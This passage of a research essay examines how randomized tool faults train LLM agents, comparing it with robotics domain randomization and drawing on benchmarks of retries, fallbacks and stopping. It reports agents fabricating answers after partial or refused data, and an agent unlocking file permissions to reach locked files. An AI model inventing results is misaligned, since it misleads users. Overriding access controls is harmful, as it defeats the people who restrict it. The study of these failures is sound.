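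Software testing researchers have proved something similar for mistakes in logical expressions, such as an "and" in place of an "or". Okun, Black and Yesha (2004) confirm a hierarchy among these mistakes, in which tests that catch one kind are guaranteed to catch certain others, so testers don't need separate tests for those. They also note from experience that tests aimed at particular kinds of fault tend to detect others. The guarantee depends on strict rules of logic, which a language model's behavior doesn't follow, so for agents only an experiment can show which faults to group this way.

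Silent faults are hard to group this way. A stale stock count looks identical to a correct one, but the agent should carry on if the count is correct and check elsewhere if it is stale. A single class for all silent faults, with the response "check against another source", would be too broad because the source differs from one tool to the next. Learning to compare an order total with its list of items doesn't teach an agent how to check a stock count.

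### Training without one category

Zhou and colleagues ran an experiment directly relevant to this idea, in which they left reward perturbations out of training. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the same method, settings and number of training steps. One copy trained only on observation and action perturbations, such as typing errors and duplicate tools. The other also trained on reward perturbations, in which tools have misleading names and details of price or speed. Each training set contained 1,881 different altered examples, repeated to make 3,905, so the second copy didn't see more data. Neither set included runtime errors. The researchers tested both copies on 696 reward cases.

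The table compares the two new models with the model trained on clean examples and with ToolRL-DR, which was trained on the full set of altered examples. The new models' accuracy on original tasks is calculated from their accuracy on reward cases and the reported gaps.

| Training examples | Original tasks | Reward cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.8% | 18.8% | 45.0 points |
| Observation and action | 61.8% | 23.0% | 38.8 points |
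| Observation, action and reward | 64.8% | 30.3% | 34.5 points |
| ToolRL-DR, full set | 64.3% | 31.2% | 33.1 points |

Training without any reward examples produced 4.2 points of the 11.5-point gain on reward cases, a little over a third. The accuracy gap between the original tasks and reward cases shrank by 6.2 points, but this overstates the transfer because 2 of those points came from a drop in accuracy on the original tasks.

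The equivalence argument is partly right. Training on the other categories improved performance on reward perturbations by 4.2 points, but adding reward examples improved it further. The 95% confidence interval for the 4.2-point gain is 1.6 to 6.8 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to the choice of test cases alone, but its size is uncertain. The interval also doesn't cover differences between training runs, and each condition had only one run.

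The categories in this experiment are similar, which probably makes transfer between them easier. Action and reward perturbations both add a rival tool, and in both cases the agent does better if it reads the description instead of trusting the name. A stale price or a tool that reports success without doing anything has much less in common with either, so transfer to such faults could well be smaller than a third.

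Even with reward cases in its training set, the model solved only 30.3% of them, compared with 64.8% of the original tasks. Broader sampling isn't enough if a model fails more than two thirds of the cases in a category it has trained on. A model with more than 3 billion parameters might learn more from the same examples.

ToolRL-DR also never trained on runtime errors, and its gain on them may only reflect recovering a habit the starting model already had. But the starting model solved only about 16% of reward cases, fewer than any of the trained versions, so on those ToolRL-DR learned something new from the altered examples.

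Zhou and colleagues could hold out reward perturbations because they had already listed them and written the tests. A trainer can't hold out a fault that nobody has thought of, and estimating how many such faults remain is a separate statistical problem. Their eight extra kinds include silent failures, which give some idea of what transfer would require. If a refund tool reports success without issuing the refund, the agent has to look up the order again to notice. ToolRL-DR's training doesn't reward that second lookup, because no tool runs during training and each example ends with the model's answer.

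## Do faults occur independently of the task?

A trainer with a complete list of faults would still have to decide when each one occurs. The simplest rule is to make every call equally likely to fail, whatever the agent has asked for. Roboticists sample friction values in much the same way. This assumes that the random variation is independent of the task. That assumption is often false for software, where many calls fail because of what they contain.

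### The assumption in symbols

Rabinovitz, Grupen and Tamar (2021), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization*, state the assumption formally. They divide the causes of an observation into a relevant part x and an irrelevant part e. In a picture of a block on a table, x could be the block's position and e its texture. A rendering engine combines them into the observation o(x, e). The network should predict a label y, here the position, and a loss function l measures its error. Domain randomization then minimizes the average loss over random draws of both parts:

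$$\mathcal{L}_{DR}=\mathbb{E}_{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x,e}\big[\,l(o(x,e),\,y)\,\big]$$

Averaging over e and x separately assumes they are independent, so p(x, e) = p(x)·p(e). If the label doesn't depend on e either, this training encourages the network to ignore e.

Their paper also shows how randomization can fail when the randomized features depend on the task. They study networks that learn to recognize which later video frame belongs with an earlier one. If every simulated video has its own random textures, a network can match frames by the textures it was supposed to learn to ignore, and it learns less about the objects. Rabinovitz and colleagues fix this by giving the earlier and later frames different random textures, which they can do because they control the simulator.

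For an agent, x is the customer's request and e is the pattern of tool faults. If x and e are independent, a request for one order is as likely to run into a timeout as a request for ten years of orders.

### What friction corresponds to

Friction nearly satisfies p(x, e) = p(x)·p(e). The puck simulator draws friction without regard to where the puck has to go. A real table may wear smooth where a robot pushes most often, which links friction to the task, but such links are usually weak. Friction still isn't irrelevant in the sense of the formula, because the right push depends on it.

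A timeout results from the query and a hidden property of the software, such as a database's time limit, just as a puck stopping short results from the push and the friction of the surface. Peng's program drew the friction at random and then computed how far each push carried the puck. Injecting timeouts at random is instead like making a random 6% of pushes stop short, which Peng's program never did.

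Some tool faults do strike whatever the agent is doing. A dropped network connection is one, and independent draws describe it about as well as they describe a robot's sensor noise. Others depend on the content of the call:

- A query over ten years of orders exceeds the time limit, while a query over last week's doesn't.
- The apostrophe in "O'Brien" ends a text string too early, and a badly written parser rejects the request.
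- A search that returns at most 50 results is complete for most customers and wrong for the one with 212 orders.

### A timeout that depends on the query

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks, each with one database query. A tenth of the tasks need a large query, and half of the large queries time out every time the agent runs them. The other 9,000 queries are small. One percent of those time out once and work on the second attempt. That makes 500 timeouts on large queries and 90 on small ones, an overall rate of 5.9%. A trainer who injects timeouts at random at the same rate gets the right total in the wrong places:

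| | Real service | Random injection |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks whose first call times out | 590 | 590 |
| Of these, large queries | 500 (85%) | 59 (10%) |
| Of these, small queries | 90 (15%) | 531 (90%) |
| Timeouts that vanish when the agent repeats the call | 90 (15%) | 555 (94%) |

In training, repeating a call that timed out works 94% of the time for large and small queries alike. Splitting a query into twelve monthly pieces takes twelve calls, so if training penalizes extra calls at all, the agent learns to repeat instead. In the real service, repeating never works for a large query, and splitting is the right response to 500 of the 590 timeouts. An agent that gives up after three repetitions fails 5% of its real tasks, compared with about one in 80,000 in training.

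In this example, the agent can see the size of its query and tell from it exactly which response will work. Injecting faults at random breaks that link, just as new textures break the link between a video's texture and the right answer. Breaking the link is the purpose of changing textures, but with query size it trains the agent to ignore information it needs.

How much this matters depends on how often large queries time out. If a tenth of them timed out instead of half, they would still account for 53% of the timeouts. If only 1% did, they would account for 10%, and random injection would distribute timeouts correctly between large queries and the rest.

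The agent's retries also inflate the timeout rate in the logs. If it repeats each timed-out call up to three times, the logs contain 11,590 calls and 2,090 timeouts. A trainer who copies the logged rate would inject timeouts into 18% of calls, three times the rate for first attempts.

If injected timeouts are permanent and break the whole tool for the episode, small queries fail too. Splitting a large query is then useless, and the agent learns to switch tools or give up. To teach splitting, the training would need timeouts that go away when the agent sends smaller queries.

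### Correlated faults still fit the theory

None of this contradicts the theorems of Chen and colleagues, because the transition rule of an environment in their set U may depend on the state and the action in any way. For example, U can include a service that times out on queries over 100,000 rows.

Injection by independent draws never generates that environment. For one tool, it produces only environments m_p of the form

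$$P_{m_p}(\text{timeout}\mid s,a)=p\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and every call } a$$

A trainer can draw a new p between 0 and 1 for every episode. In each resulting environment, a large query is as likely to succeed as a small one. No value of p reproduces the service in the example, so U does not contain the real environment, however wide the range of p.

### Errors that the agent causes

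Many errors come from the agent itself. These aren't strictly tool faults, because a tool that rejects a wrong argument is working as described. But the agent gets the same kind of message in either case and has to work out whether the service failed or its own call was wrong.

*CRITICTOOL* (2025), a benchmark of how models handle failed calls, separates unstable services from four kinds of error that the model causes: picking an unsuitable tool, calling one that doesn't exist, passing the wrong set of parameters, and giving a parameter a wrong value. According to *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), most models consistently make errors in the values and types of the parameters they pass.

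Some of these errors depend directly on the request. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites an experiment in which models received requests that lacked a required parameter. The models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking for the missing one. Such a request can therefore lead to a call that is rejected each time the model repeats it. Invented names are an exception. In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025), altering tool documents, user requests and tool outputs usually didn't make models invent names more often.

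The kind of error also depends on the tool, and the task determines which tools an agent uses. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), another agent benchmark, sorted failed calls by tool type. Among calls to the command shell, 53.3% of failures came from faulty commands or scripts and 27.3% from missing files or paths. Among file tools, missing files or paths caused 59.5% of failures. Every failure of the tools for messages and stored state was a runtime error in the tool. These counts suggest that an injector is unrealistic if it draws the same mix of errors for every tool, though they don't show whether a path was missing because the agent mistyped it or because someone had moved the file.

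Retrying can cause errors. If a service allows 60 calls a minute and counts rejected ones, an agent that immediately retries a rejected call uses up more of its allowance and prolongs the problem. An injector with a fixed error rate doesn't reproduce this, so training doesn't penalize agents for retrying too soon.

In *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks, most models tested were less likely to finish a task when they made more tool-call errors. The paper concludes that misunderstanding a tool hurts performance, but a difficult task could cause both the errors and the failure. Software engineers studied this kind of common cause in the 1980s.

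### When every program fails on the same inputs

Engineers wanted to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately. All the versions would run at once, and the system would use the majority's answer. If each version failed on one input in a thousand, and the failures were independent, two given versions would fail together on one input in a million.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this calculation is too optimistic. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose version would fail on it. Let Q be the distribution of inputs in actual use. A randomly chosen version then fails with probability p = ∫θ dQ, and two independently written versions both fail with probability ∫θ² dQ. The excess over the independent prediction is

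$$\int \theta(x)^2\,dQ-\Big(\int \theta(x)\,dQ\Big)^2=\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The variance of θ is zero only if θ has the same value for practically every input, so the versions fail independently only if all inputs are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If someone picks a condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

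The difference can be much larger. Eckhardt and Lee considered versions that fail on average on 2 inputs in 10,000, with the failures concentrated on about 1% of the inputs. To get below one failure in a billion by majority vote, an engineer who assumes independence would use 5 versions, but under their model 17 are needed. They had no data on θ and chose a distribution that seemed reasonable to them.

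The evidence came from Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students, 9 in Virginia and 18 in California, to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone from the same carefully checked specification, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with a reference program's.

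Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent (a figure derived from the paper's test statistic). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program and one California program failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent.

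Some programmers had made the same mistake. When checking whether three points lie on a line, for instance, more than one had tested for an angle of zero and forgotten 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others. They warn that their result is for one small program and may not extend to other programs.

An agent's repeated calls resemble several versions of a program run on the same input. In the timeout example, the first call and its repetition both fail in 5% of tasks. If each call failed independently 5.9% of the time, both would fail in 0.35% of tasks.

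Backup tools raise the same problem. Suppose one customer in a hundred has a name with an unusual character, and two search tools from different companies each fail on half of those names. Each tool then fails on 0.5% of customers. If their failures within that group are unrelated, both fail on 0.25% of customers. A trainer who injects faults into each tool independently at 0.5% would produce a joint failure for only 0.0025% of customers, a hundredth of the real rate. The trained agent would trust its backup too much.

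A better backup fails on different inputs. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to versions produced by different methods. It showed that diverse methods reduce joint failures and could in theory make them rarer than they would be if the versions failed independently. If two tools have different difficulty functions, the probability that both fail differs from the independent prediction by the covariance of the two functions, which can be negative. An agent whose search by name fails might therefore do better to search by order number than to try a second search by name.

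These results concern mistakes in program logic, and provider outages don't follow the same pattern. Two tools in the same data center may fail together for a reason unrelated to their inputs.

### Faults at chosen points

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, place faults deliberately rather than at random. They argue that random placement makes it hard to compare agents fairly or to measure how efficiently an agent searches for another way to finish a task. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 basic tasks and 270 simulated tools modeled on real services.

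Each task is a graph in which the output of one tool feeds into the next. A hundred tasks have only one path, while the others include alternatives, such as a second tool that does the same job or a different sequence of tools with the same result. Zhu and colleagues list all valid paths in advance, so they know which recoveries are possible.

Every task runs without a fault and with each of four kinds of fault (loud or silent, transient or permanent), for a total of 2,000 cases. A task's profile specifies which tool fails and what it returns. If the task has interchangeable tools, the fault attaches to whichever one the agent calls first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck. A transient fault affects only the first call to the tool.

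Zhu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and measured how often an agent recovered after encountering a fault. Recovery means repeating the call after a transient fault, finding another path after a permanent one, or stopping when no other path exists. The averages below are for agents whose instructions warned of tool failures and outlined ways to recover. The figures for silent faults are calculated from the gaps the researchers report.

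| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Loud fault | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent fault | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Agents were good at repeating a call after an error message and much worse at everything else. Randomly injected errors that vanish on the next call would therefore mostly train what these models already do best. The warning also matters. When there were no faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of tasks. With a loud transient fault, it completed 49.0% without the warning and 75.5% with it. With a loud permanent fault, it completed 27.0% without the warning and 39.5% with it.

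Larger models recovered only slightly better. Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.9 points more success on tasks without faults but only 4.9 points more recovery. Six models are few for fitting such a trend, and they differ in ways other than size.

ToolMaze doesn't place faults at random, but its faults are still independent of what a call contains. Its software checks which tool the agent called, not whether the query was large or the name unusual, so an agent can't recover by making a smaller request. Within a group of interchangeable tools, at most one ever fails. Knight and Leveson observed the opposite, so switching tools may be more reliable in ToolMaze than in practice. Limiting failures to one tool per group keeps the task solvable and the correct answer known. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) introduces ToolBench-X, a benchmark that also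 guarantees a way to recover.

Any fixed rule for placing faults can also create a regularity that real software lacks. If a silent fault affects only the first call to a tool, an agent can catch it by calling every tool twice and comparing the results. In one test, *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) changed one line of ToolMaze so that the fault lasts two calls. Because ToolMaze returns a prepared response for each fault, the two results then agree and are both wrong. AgentRobustBench similarly puts its error on the first call of every test, which is reasonable for comparing models but would be a bad rule for training them.

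### What nobody seems to have measured

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how the failure rate of tools in live services depends on what the calls contain. The error counts above come from benchmarks, and the results on redundant software come from programs written for an experiment. So nobody can yet say whether the timeout example is typical or extreme.

A company could use its own logs to check whether faults occur independently of the task. If faults are independent of a call's content, a call that has just failed is no more likely to fail when repeated than any other call. In the example, 85% of timed-out calls fail again when repeated, whereas 5.9% of first calls fail. A short outage would also make repeated calls fail, so the analyst should compare the repeated call with other calls to the same tool at about the same time. If those succeed while the repeated call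 keeps failing, the call itself is probably the cause. The logs have to record each call's arguments and result size as well as its error code.

### Making faults depend on content

A defender of randomization can reply that trainers don't have to inject faults independently of the task. They could instead randomize the rule that causes the faults. At the start of each episode, the program draws a limit, say between 1,000 and 1,000,000 rows, and every query above it times out until the episode ends. Like friction in a physics simulation, the limit is independent of the task and stays fixed for the episode, and the agent can discover it. If a query for 50,000 rows fails and one for 10,000 succeeds, the agent has learned that the limit is between 10,000 and 50,000 rows.

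Randomizing the row limit at which a query times out restores the analogy, but it requires more knowledge than writing a list of error messages. The trainer has to know that the number of rows triggers the timeout and choose a plausible range for the limit. The simulated database must return correct partial results so that an agent that splits its query can add them up. ToolRL-DR couldn't use such a rule because no tools run during its training. The mix of large and small queries also has to be realistic, which requires some idea of what users ask for.

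Some of this knowledge is easy to get. Providers often publish their rate limits and the maximum number of results per page. Trainers can also run the real software on a copy of the data, so that large queries time out and odd names break the parser without anyone writing a rule. If the simulated tools check their inputs, as RandomWorld's tools do, the agent's own mistakes cause errors without any injection, and these errors become rarer as the agent improves. But a company usually can't run its own copy of another company's service, and faults there that depend on content may be discovered only after customers encounter them.

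A simpler method doesn't require knowing what triggers the fault. The program decides once for each combination of tool and arguments whether the call fails, and keeps to that decision. Repeating a failed call then always fails, while a changed call gets a new draw. An agent would learn to change a failed call instead of repeating it, which is closer to the right response when a query is too large. It wouldn't learn which change to make, though, because reordering the columns would work as well as asking for fewer rows. None of the experiments described here tests this method.

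A wrong rule about what causes faults can also do harm. If timeouts come from heavy traffic at certain hours, an agent trained to attribute them to query size will split its query into twelve smaller ones and add to the traffic, when it only needed to wait.

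## Does the right response stay the same when a tool fails?

Even a trainer who knows the cause of every fault has to decide what the agent should do about it and reward the agent for doing that. Roboticists rarely face this decision because their goal is the same in every simulator. For example, a puck should reach its target whether the table is rough or smooth.

### Three effects of a change

A change in conditions can leave the right action unchanged, force the agent to reach the same goal in a different way, or make the goal impossible to reach.

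| Effect | Example for an agent | Right response | Closest case in robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same action | A typing error in the request | Make the usual call | Random colors on a table |
| Another route | A renamed parameter, or a dead tool with a substitute | Change the call or use the substitute | Random friction |
| No route | The only suitable tool is gone | Stop and tell the user | A target beyond the arm's reach |

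Randomized images belong in the first row, as do most of AgentRobustBench's typing errors. One altered request reads "Find teh type of gene mutaiton", and the correct call is still a lookup of the same gene variant. Some typing errors don't fit this row. In a request for a hospital appointment, they changed the patient's name to "Jonh" and the doctor's to "Dr. Smmith". The model that checked the altered texts rated this request ambiguous, because an agent can safely correct "teh" but may need to ask how a patient spells his name.

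Randomized physics mostly belongs in the second row, because a change in friction changes how the robot should push but not its goal. Roboticists have little reason to train for the cases in the third row, and automatic domain randomization would tend to remove them because it narrows ranges that the policy can't handle.

Tool faults occur in all three rows. The theorems of Chen, Hu and colleagues assume that every environment has the same reward, which causes a problem in the third row. If the reward is 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise, every policy earns 0 where no route exists, so the gap to the best policy is also 0. Training on this reward therefore doesn't favor an agent that reports the problem over one that repeats the call fifty times or one that invents an answer.

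A robot infers friction from its physical effects, whereas an agent usually learns about a fault from text, and services can send the same text for different reasons.

### One error message, opposite lessons

One of AgentRobustBench's six runtime errors is a failed authorization, described as "HTTP 401/403". A server sends code 401 when it doesn't accept the caller's credentials and 403 when it refuses the request, whoever is calling. The error that the benchmark's software injects is always a 401, with the message that the credentials "are invalid or expired".

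Zhou and colleagues then score the agent's next turn, with full credit for a retry with the correct tool and none for giving up. Whether that is a good rule depends on why the service sent the message:

| Cause of the message | Best response | Score in AgentRobustBench |
|---|---|---|
| A brief fault in the login service | Repeat the call | Full |
| An expired token | Get a new token, then repeat the call | Zero |
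| An administrator has withdrawn access | Stop and tell the user | Zero |

The second row is a realistic case. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the agent has to add a lunch to a user's calendar with a call that includes a security token. If the service rejects the token as expired, a careful agent would request a new one with the available `GetUserToken` tool. But the published rule gives credit only for calling the calendar tool on that turn, so the careful agent gets nothing, while an agent that sends the rejected token again gets full credit.

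The bug report behind this error type doesn't support the rule either. It describes LangChain software that left the authorization header out of its requests, so repeating a request would fail until someone fixed the software.

Other papers differ on whether an agent should retry after an authorization error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) uses a 403 from a data service as an example of an error the agent can't fix, and counts stopping and telling the user as correct. In the test environment of *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), a call that fails for lack of authorization always fails again. The paper also tests a second model that supervises the agent and is instructed to advise against retrying after a 401. In the training environment of *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), randomly injected authorization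 errors never make the same tool fail more than twice in a row, so retrying eventually works unless the episode also blocks the tool.

An agent trained with AgentRobustBench's rule would therefore learn to repeat a call that the other rules would teach it to abandon. The persistence ToolRL-DR learned helps when a login service fails briefly but is useless when someone has withdrawn access.

In the benchmark's defense, repeating a request once is usually harmless if the request only reads data, and the second response shows whether the fault was transient. Retrying once and then reporting would be a sensible habit in all of these environments. But the standard test ends after the agent's second turn, so it can't distinguish an agent that would stop after one retry from one that would keep trying.

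Going around a refusal is riskier than repeating a request. Some of the faults in Kaynar's environment are files that the operating system won't let the agent read. An agent could change the file's permissions, but the researchers normally prevent this. When they allowed it on 24 tasks, DeepSeek-V4, a reasoning model, went from 9.7% to 81.9% correct answers, while Llama-3.1-8B went only from zero to 4.2%. The researchers had locked these files as a test, so unlocking them was a clever recovery. On a company's server, someone may have locked the file to keep the agent out, and a trainer who rewards unlocking teaches the agent to override access controls.

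### What agents notice

An agent has to notice that something is wrong before it can choose the right response. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured noticing and recovery separately, using 24 multi-step tasks in simulated services such as a file system, a trading platform and a travel agency. Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families attempted each task several times, for a total of 1,920 runs. The study included one ordinary model and one reasoning model, which deliberates at length before it acts, from each family.

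Most runs included one fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a wrong value in the correct format. A wrong value could be a number off by 20 to 60% or a list with an item missing. Another language model read the call, the result and the agent's next words, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge wasn't told which runs contained faults, and its judgments matched a human's labels in 85.9% of 92 cases.

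A run counted as recovered if it left the simulated service in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs of a model often end differently, so the last row gives a baseline for each column:

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
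| Wrong value, no error | 58.8% | 60.4% |
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |

Agents noticed the three faults that produced error messages almost equally often, although each calls for a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the presence of an error message rather than to the content of a tool's output. When there was no error message, they missed the fault in about 41% of runs.

Agents often failed to recover from faults they noticed. They recovered in 55.6% of the runs where they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those where they didn't. The comparison is rough because wrong values were both hard to notice and easy to recover from by this measure, since a wrong value that the agent only reads changes what it tells the user, not the state of the service. Among runs with the same fault, agents recovered more often when they noticed it, but the link was no longer statistically significant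 once Kraishan also accounted for differences between models.

The reasoning models did not clearly differ from their ordinary counterparts in recovery from tool failures. They treated results as problems 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Telling models to check the result after every call also had no measurable effect, but Kraishan tested this on only one pair of models.

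The missing tool was the only fault that clearly reduced recovery, and the one a retry can't fix. But an agent that correctly stops and reports that a necessary tool is gone counts as a failure, because it leaves the service in a different state from a fault-free run. Some of the fall in recovery from 63.3% to 39.9% may come from agents responding reasonably.

### Honest failures and invented answers

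Kaynar and colleagues sort runs by whether the agent gave the correct answer, reported no result, or stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. They call the last outcome fabrication.

The RetryRealistic environment uses real files, databases and a small web server on the researchers' own machine. It has 30 tasks, each with a known answer and an alternative way to get it, and nine types of fault. Transient faults disappear on a retry half the time. Four agents completed 2,100 runs with faults. DeepSeek-V4 did best on both correctness and fabrication, answering correctly in 67.6% of its runs and fabricating answers in 5.5%. Llama-3.1-8B did worst on both, at 18.9% and 25.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, at 62.9%, but fabricated answers in 19.0% of its runs.

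The outcome also depended on the fault. The table gives five of the nine types, averaged over the four agents:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | No result claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Authorization required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| File permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

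In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. Agents rarely repeated the faulty call when data was partial or garbled, and Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the agents usually accepted the data as valid at first sight.

To check that the content of the tool's reply affected how agents responded, the researchers kept the task and the position of the fault fixed and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after an explicit refusal. The gap between partial data and a refusal was large for DeepSeek-V4 (25% and 0%) but small for Llama-3.1-8B (37% and 33%).

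Kaynar and colleagues argue that the type of fault determines how an agent fails more than the choice of model does, but their analysis supports a weaker claim. The type of fault accounts for about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model for about 4%, so most of the variation comes from something else, such as the task or chance.

After an authorization error, 33.3% of answers were correct, not far below the 39.5% after partial data. But most agents that failed after an authorization error admitted that they had no result, whereas most that failed after partial data misled the user. A training reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else treats these failures the same.

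The researchers reduced fabrication but could not eliminate it. Adding an instruction to report unavailable data honestly lowered the overall rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but not the rate for partial data, which went from 38% to 40%. An agent can't report missing rows it hasn't noticed. The supervising model, which also used ordinary code to check that the numbers in an answer appeared in the tool results, lowered the overall rate to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. It helped least with partial data, because a wrong total often does follow from the rows the agent received.

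### The same text in a different place

An agent's response to an error message depends on more than the message's content. Woo and colleagues varied where the message appears in the conversation, testing 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

The first experiment used errors that have a clear right response. The agent should repeat the call after a dropped connection, correct it after the tool rejects an empty field, and stop and tell the user after a refusal. When a message about a temporary failure appeared in the tool's reply, five of the six models repeated the call at most 37% of the time.

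The researchers then added a note that described the failure and stated in one sentence what to do next. In one version, they deleted the failed call from the conversation and attached the note to the user's earlier request. In another, they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message after it. Llama-3.3-70B, told that a failure was permanent, stopped in 2% of cases with the first version and 100% with the second. With no note, it stopped in 95%. Stronger wording didn't help a smaller Llama model, which never stopped in 60 attempts even when the note read "Do not call any tool again."

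Apart from the two Llama models with this problem, the average difference between the two versions was close to zero. The note also states the correct action, so the experiment measures whether a model follows advice, not whether it can work out the right response.

Physical randomization has no counterpart to this effect. A rough table slows a puck by the same amount whatever the engineers call the friction and wherever they record it. A trainer who injects tool errors has to choose the error's format as well as the fault, and an agent may learn a response to that format. Agent frameworks handle failures in different ways, so a response learned in one could be weaker in another. Woo and colleagues didn't train any models, so this is only a possibility.

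The placement of the note also affected whether agents finished tasks. On ToolMaze, the benchmark with deliberately placed faults, software detected errors and added the note in a new user message. This raised success after loud faults by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. Qwen3-8B's success rate on transient faults rose from 3% to 43%. The software made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks.

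Knowing the type of fault probably matters more than where the advice is placed. The software had to guess the type from the error's wording, and it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's loud errors. A version that knew the type of every injected fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher, even though it put its advice in the tool's reply, a position that had worked less well for most models. Developers could have each tool label its errors as temporary, correctable or final, so the agent doesn't have to infer the type from a sentence.

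In a small test with a coding agent, a data service refused access in 12 runs. With the software on, the agent reported the refusal every time, after a single request. With it off, the agent using Qwen3-8B reported the refusal in 67% of runs and wrote a file of invented results in 33%. With Qwen3-32B, each happened in 50% of runs.

### Training agents to retry, switch or stop

The best reply to the concern about different responses is to include all of them in training. Dynamics randomization already teaches a policy to act differently on different tables, so an agent could learn to act differently after different faults, provided that the training environment makes each response correct some of the time. Bench2Robust takes this approach. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues built it at Amazon, and it assigns each training episode to one of three scenarios:

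- **Retry.** The original tools keep working apart from random faults, so the agent can recover by trying again.
- **Switch.** The software blocks one tool for the whole episode, and the agent has to use an equivalent one.
- **Stop.** The software blocks every route to the goal, and the agent should hand the case over to a person.

Random faults also occur in calls to tools that aren't blocked. Each call has a 60% chance of working normally and a 40% chance of one of nine faults, six loud and three silent. The software injects at most five random faults per episode and at most two in a row on the same tool. Retries therefore can't keep failing by chance, and any permanent failure is a deliberate part of the scenario.

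Chen, Nguyen and colleagues first tested seven untrained models on ten sets of tasks. Scores fell under faults in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 points, and the one increase was within the noise. The conditions were severe, and the researchers don't present the fault rates as an estimate of how often real services fail.

They then trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on 937 customer-service tasks for a shop and tested it on 402 others. They also wrote a guide that they could add to the model's instructions. It lists substitute tools, gives rules for recovery, and estimates how often an episode succeeds after each type of error in each tool. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed, averaged over five test runs:

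| Version | No faults | Faults, original tools | Faults, extra substitute tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| Original model with guide | 65.3 | 36.9 | 43.6 |
| Trained model | 64.5 | 26.4 | 38.8 |
| Trained model with guide | 63.9 | 40.8 | 45.5 |

Training alone added 6.3 points with the original tools, the guide alone added 16.8, and the two together added 20.7. None of the three noticeably changed performance when there were no faults. When 95% of calls worked normally, the trained model with the guide still scored 9 points higher than the original model.

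The training transferred only weakly. Without a guide for the new setting, the shop-trained model gained 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a separate test of tool use, gains so small that they may be due to chance. The strong effect of the guide suggests that much of what the model lacked was specific information, such as which airline tool can replace another, which it can't learn from practice with faults in a shop. During testing, the researchers also updated the guide's success estimates according to whether each earlier task had succeeded, which may be hard to do in a real service. But on the full set of tasks, including those used in training, the guide helped the original model nearly as much without these updates (37.8% completed, against 41.6% with them and 23.2% without a guide).

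The original model completed 13.5% of tasks with an authorization error, and the trained model with the guide completed 36.1%. The guide tells the agent to retry at least once after any failure, which is good advice here because the random 401 and 403 errors are temporary. But the same rule would also make an agent retry after a service had deliberately refused it access.

Repeating a call can also be harmful after an ordinary timeout. In Bench2Robust, a call that returns an explicit error never takes effect, so the agent can safely repeat a cancellation. In a live service, a refund may go through just before the connection drops, and repeating the call could pay the customer twice. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't simulate this case. Woo and colleagues recommend encouraging retries only for calls that read data, have the same effect however often they run, or are protected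 against duplication.

### Why it is hard to reward stopping

The episodes with no route to completing the task are the weakest part of the method, as Chen, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. The training reward is up to 1 for a completed task and at most 0.3 for an incomplete one, in proportion to how many of the required actions the agent took. The agent gets no reward for recognizing that a task is impossible. The underlying benchmarks' scoring programs don't credit it, and the researchers didn't add a reward for it because that might teach agents to stop too soon.

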